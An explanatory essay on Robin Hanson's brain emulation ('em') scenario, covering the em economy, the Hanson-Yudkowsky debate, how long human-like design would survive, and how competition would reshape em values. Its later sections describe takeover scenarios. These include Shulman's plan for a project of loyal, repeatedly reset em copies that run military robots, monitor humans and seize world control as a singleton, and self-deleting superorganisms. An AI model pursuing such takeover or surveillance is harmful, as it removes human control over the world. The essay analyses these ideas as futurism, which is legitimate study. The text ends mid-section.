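# Robin Hanson on brain emulations and the survival of human values

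## What a brain emulation is and what Hanson predicts

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a scan and accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such a model an "em"; older writers called it an "upload". An emulation would count as artificial intelligence, since it would run on a computer and could do a person's work, but engineers would copy it from a human brain instead of writing or training it as they do other AI.

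Hanson first described a society of brain emulations in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He also holds that if emulations take over human work before other AI does, the distant future will resemble present humanity for longer than it otherwise would. That claim depends on what an emulation is and what sort of economy emulations would create.

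### From brain to software

To make a brain emulation, technicians would scan a human brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a computer model that processes signals according to them. Hanson (2016) writes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that a good enough model would respond to what it sees and hears very much as the original person would. People could talk with it and persuade it to take a job.

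Brain emulation requires three technologies: scanning with enough spatial and chemical detail, a signal-processing model for every type of brain cell, and cheap, fast computers. In 2016, Hanson thought none of them was good enough yet but expected all three to be ready within roughly a century.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how the mind works. Hanson explains why in an interview that Horgan published as *When Simulations Replace Reality*, using the example of moving a program from an old computer to a new one. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new program based on that guess. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing the emulator requires thorough knowledge of the old machine but no knowledge of the program. Building AI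 from scratch is like rewriting the program, and emulating a brain is like writing the emulator.

The modeler therefore has to understand the machine, meaning the small parts of the brain. In 1994 Hanson left open whether those parts were synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each would have a limited number of internal states and ways to interact with its neighbors, and the modeler would need a rule for how those interactions change its state. Hanson argued that such rules must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite and because brain states survive small disturbances such as a warm bath. Finding the rules might still be hard, and Hanson expected early emulations to go mad because of errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion.

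The main scientific uncertainty is which features of the brain an emulation must reproduce. People can port software without understanding it, but only if they understand the language it was written in, and neuroscientists do not yet know everything that belongs to the brain's language. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists gap junctions, particular proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is unsettled, and describes inferring what a neuron does from its structure alone as an unsolved problem. This is a problem for Hanson's recipe because detailed scanning destroys the brain, and researchers will not be able to record the activity of most individual cells in a large living brain for the foreseeable future.

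Scanning has advanced a good deal. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete wiring diagram, that of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In 2026 Google Research announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain in *A connectomics milestone*. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault investigated the videos in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

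Lifelike behavior can mislead even in careful work. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected the wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although the model made no biological sense, as the experimenters intended. Zanichelli and colleagues guard against this error by reserving the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs because it has the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't. Hanson defines emulation more loosely, in terms of input and output behavior. But an argument about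 inherited values needs the stricter definition, because those values would have to guide the copy in situations that nobody had tested.

### Hanson's method

*The Age of Em* is a work of applied social science. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then works out, topic by topic, what standard economics, physics, psychology and sociology imply about a world that contains them. When a detail is uncertain, he picks the most likely value, or a simple one that lets him continue the analysis. The answers have to form one consistent scenario.

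Hanson's predictions depend on several assumptions. Engineers can copy emulations and run them at different speeds, but they understand brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. Other AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which leaves a long period when emulated workers are in demand. Hanson based this last assumption on the pace of AI research before large language models. He had asked experienced researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years, and they usually answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level. At that rate, the typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level. If the estimate is wrong, the em era may be brief or may never start, though his analysis of what emulations would do could still be sound.

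Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He argues that a worldwide limit on copying would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage, and that people everywhere would be tempted to evade it to profit from cheap labor. The world would be different if governments did manage to enforce a limit, but Hanson discusses that case only briefly.

"I'm not advocating for this world," Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), describing the aim as portraying a likely scenario. However, Hanson told Horgan that the scenario may not happen and that any future with at least a one percent chance deserves a book. Hanson is much more confident about what would follow from cheap emulations than about whether they will arrive.

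### The em economy

Nearly everything in the scenario follows from how easy software is to copy. A human worker takes two decades to raise and train, but a copy of a trained emulation can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on.

In 1994, Hanson illustrated the effect on wages with an emulated contract lawyer who is offered the chance to copy herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to start in debt for its own hardware, provided that wages were high enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wages of contract lawyers fall to the lowest level she will accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few who accepted would be enough to fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

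Hanson later estimated that almost all wages would settle within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting one emulation's hardware and supporting utilities. This would happen once about a thousand people had been scanned to compete for jobs and engineers had found about a thousand useful tweaks. Economists call such wages Malthusian, and most humans lived on them before the industrial era. Emulations would be poor in this sense but not hungry or cold, since virtual comforts cost little.

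The main figures of the scenario are these:

| Feature | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|
| Population | Soon grows toward trillions |
| Wages | Near the cost of running an emulation |
| Typical speed | About 1,000 times human speed |
| Doubling time of the economy | A month or less, against about 15 years today |
| Origin of most emulations | Fewer than 1,000 humans |
| Length of the era | Perhaps one or two calendar years |

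Hanson calls all the emulations copied from one original human a "clan". Employers would choose the most productive originals and copy them many times, so a typical emulation would be about as exceptional, by present standards, as an Olympic gold medalist or a head of state. Most would be near the age of peak productivity, which is fifty or more subjective years, and most would exist only for a short task.

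Buyers can choose how fast an emulation runs, because the cost of running it rises roughly in proportion to its speed. A typical emulation, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience about eighty-three years in a calendar month. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, but this emulation would live through only one doubling in those eighty-three subjective years, whereas a person today sees one about every fifteen years. Hanson therefore expects the em world to seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours seems to us.

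The em economy grows quickly because its factories can make workers as well as machines, more than because ems think fast. Today an economy can build machines quickly but not workers, and the shortage of labor limits the growth of everything else. Hanson estimates the doubling time in two ways, from how long present-day factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and from the historical pattern in which farming grew faster than foraging and industry faster than farming. The first estimate is firmer, because a pattern drawn from three eras is weak evidence for a number as specific as a few weeks.

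### What happens to biological humans

Humans could not compete for work in this economy. Other machines are so unlike people that people and machines can each keep the tasks they do best. But emulations are close substitutes for humans, so an emulation that is cheaper than a human at one job is probably cheaper at nearly all of them. Hanson tells MIT IDE that all humans would quickly have to retire.

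Hanson predicts that humans as a group could live comfortably on their investments. They would begin the era owning much of what the em (brain emulation) economy needs, and investments in an economy that doubles monthly grow at about that pace. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink while the total rose fast. Hanson pictures them living on most of the Earth's surface, away from a few dense, hot cities full of computer hardware. But a person with no assets, insurance or charity to draw on would have no income, and he advises people to arrange such protection beforehand, since the change could come within five years of its first clear signs.

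Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that emulations would leave humans in peace and continue to respect their property. He points out that people today rarely kill retirees and take their savings. Part of the reason is surely that today's workers expect to grow old themselves. Most emulations would never become biological humans, but they would retire. After a subjective century or two of work, their minds would grow inflexible, and they could move to slow, cheap hardware for an indefinite life of leisure. These slow retirees would depend on stable property rights just as humans do, so humans would have an ally among the emulations. The larger danger, on this view, is war or revolution among the emulations, who might go through a few thousand years of history in a few calendar years.

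### The 2008 AI-Foom debate

Many of the objections to this picture are older than the book. In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the future of AI in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. The institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a fast, local jump in which one AI improves itself until it far exceeds everyone else. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own design could do this, perhaps within days. Hanson expected improvements to come from many small insights spread over many competing groups, so that no single project would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

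Hanson used emulations as his test case in the debate. He predicted that dozens of groups would race to build the first one, that information would leak between them, and that the leader would be at most about a year ahead. Shulman replied that a one-year lead might be plenty. The first project could copy its best and most loyal engineers by the million, run them at high speed and set them to work on better emulations. It might become a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent or coalition with effective control of the world. A world government with its own military would qualify, so a singleton need not be a tyrant or a single mind.

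Shulman and Yudkowsky also doubted that humans would keep their investments. Shulman observed that most genocides of the previous hundred years had targeted unusually prosperous minorities, a description that would roughly fit retired humans. Hanson answered that war had become rare, and that emulations would spread as other cost-saving technologies do, because those who adopt them profit. His answer explains why firms would buy emulated labor better than it explains why trillions of poor emulations would leave a rich minority alone.

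A singleton made of copies would have to stay united, and Shulman raised the problem of value drift. This is unchosen change in the values of a mind, a population or a line of descendants. Shulman proposed regularly returning the copies to saved earlier states, and having earlier versions test how learning and modification had affected the values of later ones. Hanson was unconvinced that early copies would cooperate so well, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight.

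## Why Hanson expects emulations to preserve more of humanity than other AI

Hanson argues that emulations would preserve more of humanity than other AI in two ways. They would start out with minds much like ours, and human-like minds, along with the jobs and institutions that suit them, would last longer than if other AI replaced people directly. But he expects many of the values people hold today to disappear.

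An emulation is a model that behaves as a particular person would, so it also wants what that person wants, at least at first. Hanson expects emulations to feel pride and shame, to remember a past and to have friends, lovers and bosses. Their psychology might differ from the human average, but he thinks it would usually be "near the range of human variation".

How long the resemblance lasts depends partly on engineering. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum post reviewing the technology, distinguishes two kinds of rules that modelers need. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within seconds, but they understand much less about how the connections between neurons change over hours and days, as they do when people learn. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might come to resemble someone who had taken a drug for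 years, still recognizably the same person but with altered emotions and personality. An emulation could therefore begin with human values and lose some of them before competition had any effect.

Hanson writes on the book's website that emulations "reject many of the values we hold dear". He thinks new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations, and the em economy would be a very new situation. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects the book's predictions, including that emulations would care more about hard work, religion and self-control and less about self-expression, tolerance and art. Hanson also does not expect the em era to last. He told Horgan that something new would follow it, but that he did not know what.

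### The legacy argument

Hanson's case for the longer survival of human-like design starts from how hard it is to influence the distant future. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, he compares this to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream. Splashing has no effect downstream because the river soon returns to its old state. Much of society behaves the same way. If someone opens a sandwich shop, another may soon close, leaving the city with as many as before.

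For billions of years, creatures have influenced the future mainly by having offspring, and for many thousands of years human groups have also done so by passing on their customs. Hanson thinks this works because the parts of a complex world keep adjusting to whatever it already contains. The more there is of some kind of thing, the more everything else comes to suit it, which makes room for more of it later. People can also leave money with instructions or try to build a world government that protects what they value, but Hanson observes that such efforts have so far had little influence on distant futures.

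In the blog post *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* (2016), Hanson applies this reasoning to software. His example is an older engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants as much influence as possible on the software of 2016. Her work fits Microsoft's systems, so she should hope they stay dominant. Later programmers would then build on her choices, but if rival systems took over, programmers would redesign much of her work from scratch. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope that new systems take over, because he can move to them early and make the choices that others build on. Someone who only wants good software in 2016 would prefer a rate of replacement in between.

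Hanson then treats human minds as the old system and ordinary software as the new one. In 2016, human minds, together with everything people had adapted to them, were still far more powerful than software. But software was improving faster, and jobs sometimes moved from humans to software but almost never back. A typical person who wants the future to contain things like themselves is in the older engineer's position.

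Hanson compares two futures. In one, software improves until it does nearly all the work. Programmers borrow what they can from the human mind, but they understand too little of the brain to borrow much. By the time they understand it better, they may have invested so heavily in other designs that switching is not worthwhile.

In the other future, emulations arrive while people still do most of the work. An emulated accountant can take over a human accountant's position, with the same boss, clients and professional rules, so firms and industries have less reason to reorganize at once. Emulations are also cheaper than humans, so human-like minds become better value relative to software. Designers who care about efficiency will use more of them and keep building systems for trade, war and politics around such minds.

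The emulations would try to take emulated brains apart and modify them, and Hanson expects them to get further with this than humans would have. Once they can separate useful parts of a brain, developers of ordinary software can build those parts into their own systems. Developers would have reason to do so because the parts already suit the emulations' economy. Software that eventually replaced the emulations would then contain pieces of human minds.

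The argument depends most on this transfer of parts. Without it, the em era might delay the arrival of alien software without changing what it was like. One reader of the post asked what lasting mark horses had left on transport by coming between walking and cars. The reply in the comments was that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people had not changed much to accommodate them. That may explain why horses are a poor test of the argument, but the reply did not offer a better test.

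The legacy would also be uneven. Most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, who, along with their parents, could hope to influence the future very directly. Everyone else would leave a more general legacy, a world that suits human-like minds.

Hanson allows in the book chapter that the direct route to other AI could be gentler than his comparison suggests, with ordinary machines taking over gradually and fitting into the social positions humans had held. He still thinks a larger upheaval is plausible because machines may differ greatly from people in what they do cheaply and well. The advantage of emulations therefore depends on how much the other AI differs from humans.

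### Counting in doublings

When Hanson says that an em future would look like us for "longer", he means through more doublings of the world economy and more technological change, not necessarily more years. For example, 120 doublings would take 1,800 years at today's rate of about one every 15 years, but ten years at a rate of one a month.

The reasoning seems to be that change comes with economic growth. Economies grow mostly through innovation, and every innovation is an opportunity to replace an old design. A human trait that lasts through 120 doublings of the economy has survived many such opportunities, whether the doublings took ten years or eighteen centuries. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would also experience those ten years as ten thousand.

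Counting in calendar years leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about which route keeps human-like minds in charge for longer. Hanson gives the arithmetic in another post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*. Suppose that other AI needs three centuries at today's pace to reach human level, which is twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, the remaining ten doublings take ten months, at one a month. Other AI then reaches human level in about 151 years instead of 300. Even if emulations stayed competitive through another 120 doublings, that would add only ten years.

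By the same arithmetic, other AI reaches human level after twenty doublings on either route, so for someone who counts in doublings, the em route can offer "longer" only if something adds doublings after that point. Hanson suggests two things that might. Emulations can improve in more ways than humans can, so software that matches a human might still fail to displace them. The software that does displace them may also have inherited parts of human minds. He doesn't estimate how many doublings this would add in either 2016 text.

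The best measure depends on what a person cares about. Counting doublings makes sense for someone who wants human-like design to survive as much innovation as possible. Someone who cares about their biological grandchildren has more reason to count years, since those grandchildren would live through the change at ordinary human speed.

### How easily people could redesign an emulation

The argument also requires emulations to stay human-like while the economy doubles repeatedly, so it depends on Hanson's assumption in the book that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks".

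He defended the assumption in a June 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, by comparing the brain to "spaghetti object code". Object code is the version of a program that a machine runs, without the readable text its programmers wrote, and spaghetti code is badly tangled, so a program that is both is very hard to modify. A critic replied that brains have modules, and that the sciences that describe them would have advanced enormously by the time anyone could make an emulation. This is a fair point, since emulation requires a good model of every type of brain cell. But an engineer could know how each cell behaves and still not know what billions of them accomplish together, which a redesign would require.

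Yudkowsky raised a different problem in 2008, in a debate that he and Hanson later published. Hanson had predicted that early teams would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude by trying many shortcuts and checking that the copy stayed sane. Yudkowsky agreed that brains would be hard to modify, but he did not see how that could be true if the savings were so easy. He argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

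Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation, which would probably contain far more detail than it needed because its builders would not know which details mattered. Later teams could remove the excess without redesigning the mind.

Recent estimates partly support this reply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* starts from a detailed brain model that needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second to run at human speed. Skipping idle synapses and using less precise arithmetic would reduce this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, including the extra computation needed for learning. This reduction of roughly 14 to 47 times requires no theory of how people think, but it is well short of a thousandfold. To reduce the computation further, engineers might remove some synapses, and finding out which ones a person can do without would teach them something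 about how the mind works. Hanson's reply therefore supports his assumption better for the first reductions in computation than for later ones.

Emulations would also do the research. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a million copies of a researcher running at a thousand times human speed, with emulated brains to experiment on. In one calendar month they would do about 83 million years of work, which Shulman thought might be enough to build a superhuman AI from scratch. Hanson's later example, in which human-level AI takes ten months, is not so different in calendar time. But the disagreement matters because ten doublings would give society far more opportunity to adapt than one.

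Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, describing emulation as "not a stable resting point" but as something that might help people build safe AI. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all mental work.) Hanson can accept that emulations are temporary, because his argument fails only if the era of emulations ends before human-like design has had time to shape what follows.

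### Which is likely to come first

Hanson's 2016 forecasts put emulations at least a century ahead of other AI. In 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably still at least a century away. Impressive demonstrations had also set off earlier AI booms, and he saw little evidence that the one then under way was different.

Hanson became more confident about emulations in the post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He raised his estimate of the chance that his book's analysis would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5 percent to 80 percent. He also relaxed the requirement that emulations arrive while humans still do most of the work. Software has an advantage over people partly because computers keep improving and brains do not. Emulations would run on computers too, so they could take back many of the jobs humans had lost. Hanson thought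 the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income.

This change weakens the legacy argument more than it weakens the scenario. If software had already been doing most of the work for some time, people would have reorganized firms, laws and communications to suit it. Emulations could win back jobs after much of the earlier human arrangement had disappeared.

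Hanson has also bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that emulations will arrive before AGI that does not come from a brain scan. Barnett posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024 the community forecast put Hanson's chance of winning at 3 percent. Hanson was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, though presenting it is not the same as predicting that emulations will come first.

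AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson expected. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. Freelance projects are only one kind of work, so the score doesn't show how close AI is to doing every job. But such a rise in thirteen months is very hard to reconcile with the slow progress Hanson assumed in his forecast.

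Brain emulation has made no comparable advance. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fly's brain but, as of spring 2026, not that of a mouse. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal was BAAIWorm, a model of the worm *C. elegans*. It reproduced basic movements but could not learn, and it was not a copy of any individual worm.

Cost is another obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain with current electron microscopes would cost on the order of $100 billion. A newer method, which swells the tissue until ordinary microscopes can see its fine structure, might reduce this to about $4 billion. Running the emulation would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, chips widely used for AI. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the world's projected supply of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000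 emulations, whereas Hanson describes an economy with trillions. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips would also cost more than a human accountant.

These figures could fall a long way, especially if AI takes over the research. Even then, according to the post, a human emulation would probably take at least a year after AGI arrived, because people or robots would still have to prepare, slice and image real tissue. Emulations might therefore arrive eventually, but without the head start they have in the legacy argument. As of late 2026, they look very unlikely to come first unless progress in other AI stalls or governments hold it back for a long time.

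In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher describes taking up brain emulation in the hope that AI whose thought and behavior came from human brains would act more in line with human values. The speed of AI development has made the researcher less certain of this.

### What AI trained on human writing inherits

Hanson's 2016 comparison also assumed that programmers could give other AI only the features of the mind they understood. Large language models have weakened this assumption. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the models learn patterns of language and behavior that no programmer had to understand or write down.

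Hanson now counts such systems among our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he urged people to let their artificial descendants adapt to new worlds and choose what to become. He defends the word in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, taking it from the general theory of Darwinian selection, where a descendant is anything that an earlier thing caused to be like itself, with a similar tendency to cause more. DNA is one way of passing on similarity and culture is another. Even a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles in the same direction has descendants, though the line soon ends. Hanson thinks AI is a much more valuable kind of descendant, because it is inheriting almost everything it can from human culture and could continue the line indefinitely.

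If he is right, emulations have less of an advantage than in the 2016 texts. Trained AI can also fit into some human jobs without much reorganization. An agent that reads a client's instructions in English and returns a finished project does what a human freelancer does, in a market that people designed for one another.

Several readers of the post were unconvinced. One objected that AI thinks differently from us and has a brain and body that work differently, so it is a poor way to spread creatures like ourselves. An emulation would copy the mechanism behind a person's behavior, including dispositions the person had never put into words. A language model learns from what people wrote and from whatever its developers reward in later training. It might give the same considerate answer as an emulation for quite different reasons, and the difference might show only in a situation its training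 did not cover. Hanson's broad definition of a descendant includes both kinds of mind, but the legacy argument depends on more than descent, because the special advantage of emulations was that they would preserve the parts of us that nobody yet knows how to write down.

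## How competition would change the values of emulations

An emulation would start out with the values of the person it was scanned from, but employers would copy some people more than others. This selection would make the most copied minds and habits the most common. For example, if employers made nearly all their copies from one of a hundred scanned people, the typical emulation would have that person's values, even though no individual had changed their mind.

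### Whom employers would copy

Competition would begin to change the values of emulations through hiring. Hanson expects the first scans to come from people at the peak of their careers and later ones from younger people, who learn more easily. Employers would then pay for copies of whoever did each job best.

Employers would also select within a clan. They would want their workers to perform predictably, but they would want their trainees to vary a lot, because they could train many copies in different ways and then copy only the most successful one. That copy's experiences in training would spread along with its skills.

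Hanson expects the em world to eliminate unproductive practices faster than ours does, because wages there would barely cover the cost of hardware. Today, someone who works a little less than the neighbors may have a smaller house. An em clan that earned a little less than its rivals might be unable to pay for the computers it ran on, and its habits would disappear with it unless other clans had adopted them.

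Competition could spread a trait among emulations quickly. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Hanson's, that 1 percent of emulations have some trait, and that in each round of copying they leave 5 percent more copies than the others do. The odds of having the trait start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.05 each round. After 100 rounds, about 57 percent of emulations have the trait, and after 200 rounds more than 99 percent do. With an advantage of only 1 percent, fewer than 3 percent would have it after 100 rounds. If a round took one subjective year, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would complete 100 rounds in about five weeks.

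The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that copies keep the trait. It also treats the trait as spreading separately from a person's other traits, but employers would copy whole people. If 1 percent of a thousand originals have the trait, that is ten people, and their politics and sense of humor would spread along with whatever made them productive. Early selection could therefore change the average emulation's values in ways unrelated to productivity.

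Choosing among existing people requires no understanding of the brain. It can make a rare personality common, but it cannot create one that no scanned human had. Emulations would also change during their lives, as people do when they join an army or move to a city. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and young emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same job.

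Hanson expects less change from the separate process of editing emulated brains, because he assumes that brains are hard to modify. He thinks engineers might weaken an inclination toward art, sex or parenting but would be unlikely to remove a major human capacity. He told Horgan that emulations would keep human desires "even when those desires are no longer functional". He expects the most deeply embedded features to last longest, especially those that support social life or that humans share with most mammals.

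### The attitudes Hanson predicts

Many of the predictions in *The Age of Em* come from a theory about wealth. Hanson thinks foragers became farmers only under strong cultural pressure, and that people have been returning to forager attitudes as industry has made them rich. Emulations would be poor again, so he expects them to care more about honor, order and hierarchy, and less about leisure, travel and variety. But he expects their attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers.

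The economist Bryan Caplan disputes the theory in a review on Econlib. He argues that income barely correlates with conservatism in the usual sense, because richer people are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. If Caplan is right, poverty alone might not make emulations more traditional, but employers could still get traditional emulations by copying people who already hold traditional values.

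Of Hanson's predictions, the one about work depends least on the theory. He expects emulations to be workaholics, "perhaps working 12 hours per subjective day", because wages would be low and employers would copy people who work hard. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), Hanson draws on studies of fatigue, which found that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. He therefore expects breaks to take up roughly a tenth of the workday and many tasks to last about an hour.

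Age would also affect attitudes, since most working emulations would be near their most productive age. Hanson cites, among other evidence, research showing that painters who work by experiment do their best work between about 46 and 52. Older people tend to be more trusting and agreeable, to lie less, and to commit fewer crimes. An economy made up mostly of emulations around fifty would therefore be more honest than ours, even if employers hadn't selected for honesty.

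The evidence on religion is more mixed. In passages from the book reproduced in the blog post *rituali e religione* (2016), Hanson writes that religious people today "tend to be happier, healthier, and more productive". They also earn more, stay married more often and commit less crime, and religious belief tends to grow stronger with age. Hanson adds that shared rules and rituals bind people to their groups. He thinks rituals have declined partly because wealth and innovation raise the status of eccentric people. Emulations would be poorer and innovation would matter less to their economy, so he expects some of that decline to reverse.

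But Hanson also cites research showing that more religious regions are less innovative, and he concludes that emulations would be less religious if this effect were strong enough. A correlation among ordinary people is also weak evidence about the few hundred most productive people in the world, who might be unusual in their religious beliefs too. Hanson's argument that religions could adapt is stronger, since most of the major ones have already survived thousands of years of social change. Christians would have to decide, for example, whether an emulation is guilty of a sin that its copy commits.

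Hanson expects emulations to marry often, because married people are more productive, but rarely to raise children. They would not need sex to reproduce, and he mentions eunuchs as a precedent for suppressing it, but he thinks the demand for sex and romance would probably persist. Clans would take over much of what families do. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and to rely on them for finance, legal liability and political representation. Clans would protect this trust by keeping members from arguing or competing with one another. His prediction about trust is plausible, but the closest evidence comes from pairs of twins, which are a poor guide to how a clan of a billion would behave.

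Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work because using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. A spur is a copy that an emulation makes for a short task and that ends or retires when the task is done. Hanson says emulations would regard the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death.

Alexander explains that the prediction doesn't require most people to agree, because at least some emulations would think this way, and they would be the ones who volunteered for work that ends with deletion. Employers would copy them, and the view would become normal. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, questions whether copies would accept their endings so calmly, since each would be a fully aware person with its own identity. Someone could agree to the arrangement in the morning and feel differently in the afternoon as the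 spur facing deletion. Employers would avoid clans whose spurs changed their minds, so selection would apply here too, but there might be a good deal of conflict in the first years.

Caplan thinks Hanson underestimates selection. He asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, emulations would resemble us much less than Hanson's book suggests. Hanson instead describes a more ambitious type of worker, who flatters bosses but also asks directly for what they want.

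Which type of emulation spread would depend partly on whether emulations could refuse a job. Hanson argues that pain must not motivate skilled workers well, since employers rarely use it today. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, he says, and fear motivated them very effectively. Emulations who could quit would benefit from knowing how to bargain, but if owners controlled them completely, docility would be worth more. Hanson thinks slavery would bring owners little profit, since free emulations would already work for about the cost of their hardware, but some owners might still want obedience for its own sake.

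### The dispute over holding values fixed

People who liked the values of the first emulations would have a reason to stop selection from changing them. In 2008 Shulman described how they might do it, in comments on "Emulations Go Foom", a post by Hanson in his debate with Yudkowsky. In Shulman's example, a leading nation develops emulation in a project like the Manhattan Project. It scans only capable people whose loyalty it trusts, then tests their copies exhaustively, even in ways that destroy some of them. It regularly resets the working copies to saved versions to keep them loyal. Some copies control military robots, and others monitor the human population. The project then extends its rule to the rest of the world and becomes a singleton with the values it started with.

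Hanson answered that most projects would want profit. They would choose people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He added that even committed believers split into factions and that even twins fight. He still expected rivals to be close behind.

Shulman called the profit assumption "a big if". He doubted any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. Even a firm that stayed private could make more money if its copies acted as a cartel, so its chief executive might choose to scan close friends and family. Copies who disagreed could vote and make the result binding, since they would know the alternative was unrestrained competition.

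Yudkowsky said that Shulman had already made much of the case, but one of Yudkowsky's remarks points to a weakness in the plan. He listed "lots of smart people that seemed nice at first all slowly going insane", and all in the same way, as a disadvantage of emulations. A million copies of one person would share that person's hidden flaws, and an earlier copy with the same fault as a later one might not notice it.

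Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, went further and argued that competition would produce the kind of group his plan needed. This "superorganism" is a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. It could save a worker at her most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward, which might multiply her productivity several times. It could also try thousands of teaching methods on copies and keep only the best student. Emulations who refused deletion could not compete. Accepting deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because members could agree to end before experience changed their values.

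Shulman's most extreme example is a war in which the side that attacks first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware, and might consider them no worse than routine daily deletions.

Shulman argued that until a singleton formed, rival groups would be under pressure to adopt any change to the brain that raised output, even if it risked insanity or altered values. He therefore suggested carefully selecting and testing the first emulations, so that the superorganisms that grew from them would stay closer to human values.

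Hanson replied in the post *Shulman On Superorgs* that species and human organizations achieve shared values within one body or one firm, but much less on larger scales. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so that workers who adapt to different jobs come to want different things. A group could prevent this by running only brief copies of one central emulation, but it would lose much of what the copies learned, because there may be no known way to merge a million minds into one. Hanson thought property rights and contracts would provide most of the same cooperation more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

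The book partly supports each of them. Hanson's prediction that emulations would trust their clans more than people trust identical twins is closer to Shulman's view than his 2008 remark about twins was. He also says that emulations could afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes, and that spurs, which are copies made for a short task, would do most of the work. Most working copies would then end before their values had time to change.

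However, spurs come from longer-lived emulations who keep learning their jobs. In such a fast-growing economy, a saved version would soon be out of date and need retraining, which could change its values. Only a project with no close rivals could accept the loss of skill and keep using old versions. So the disagreement depends mainly on how far ahead the first project would be, and on whether a government or competing firms controlled the copying. Shulman's argument also requires tests that can reliably detect a change in values.

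### Competition as a remedy for cultural drift

Hanson has since begun to worry about a lack of selection among humans. He uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in shared norms and marks of status that make a culture worse at sustaining itself and that selection fails to correct. Value drift is broader, because it also includes changes in values that selection causes without anyone choosing them.

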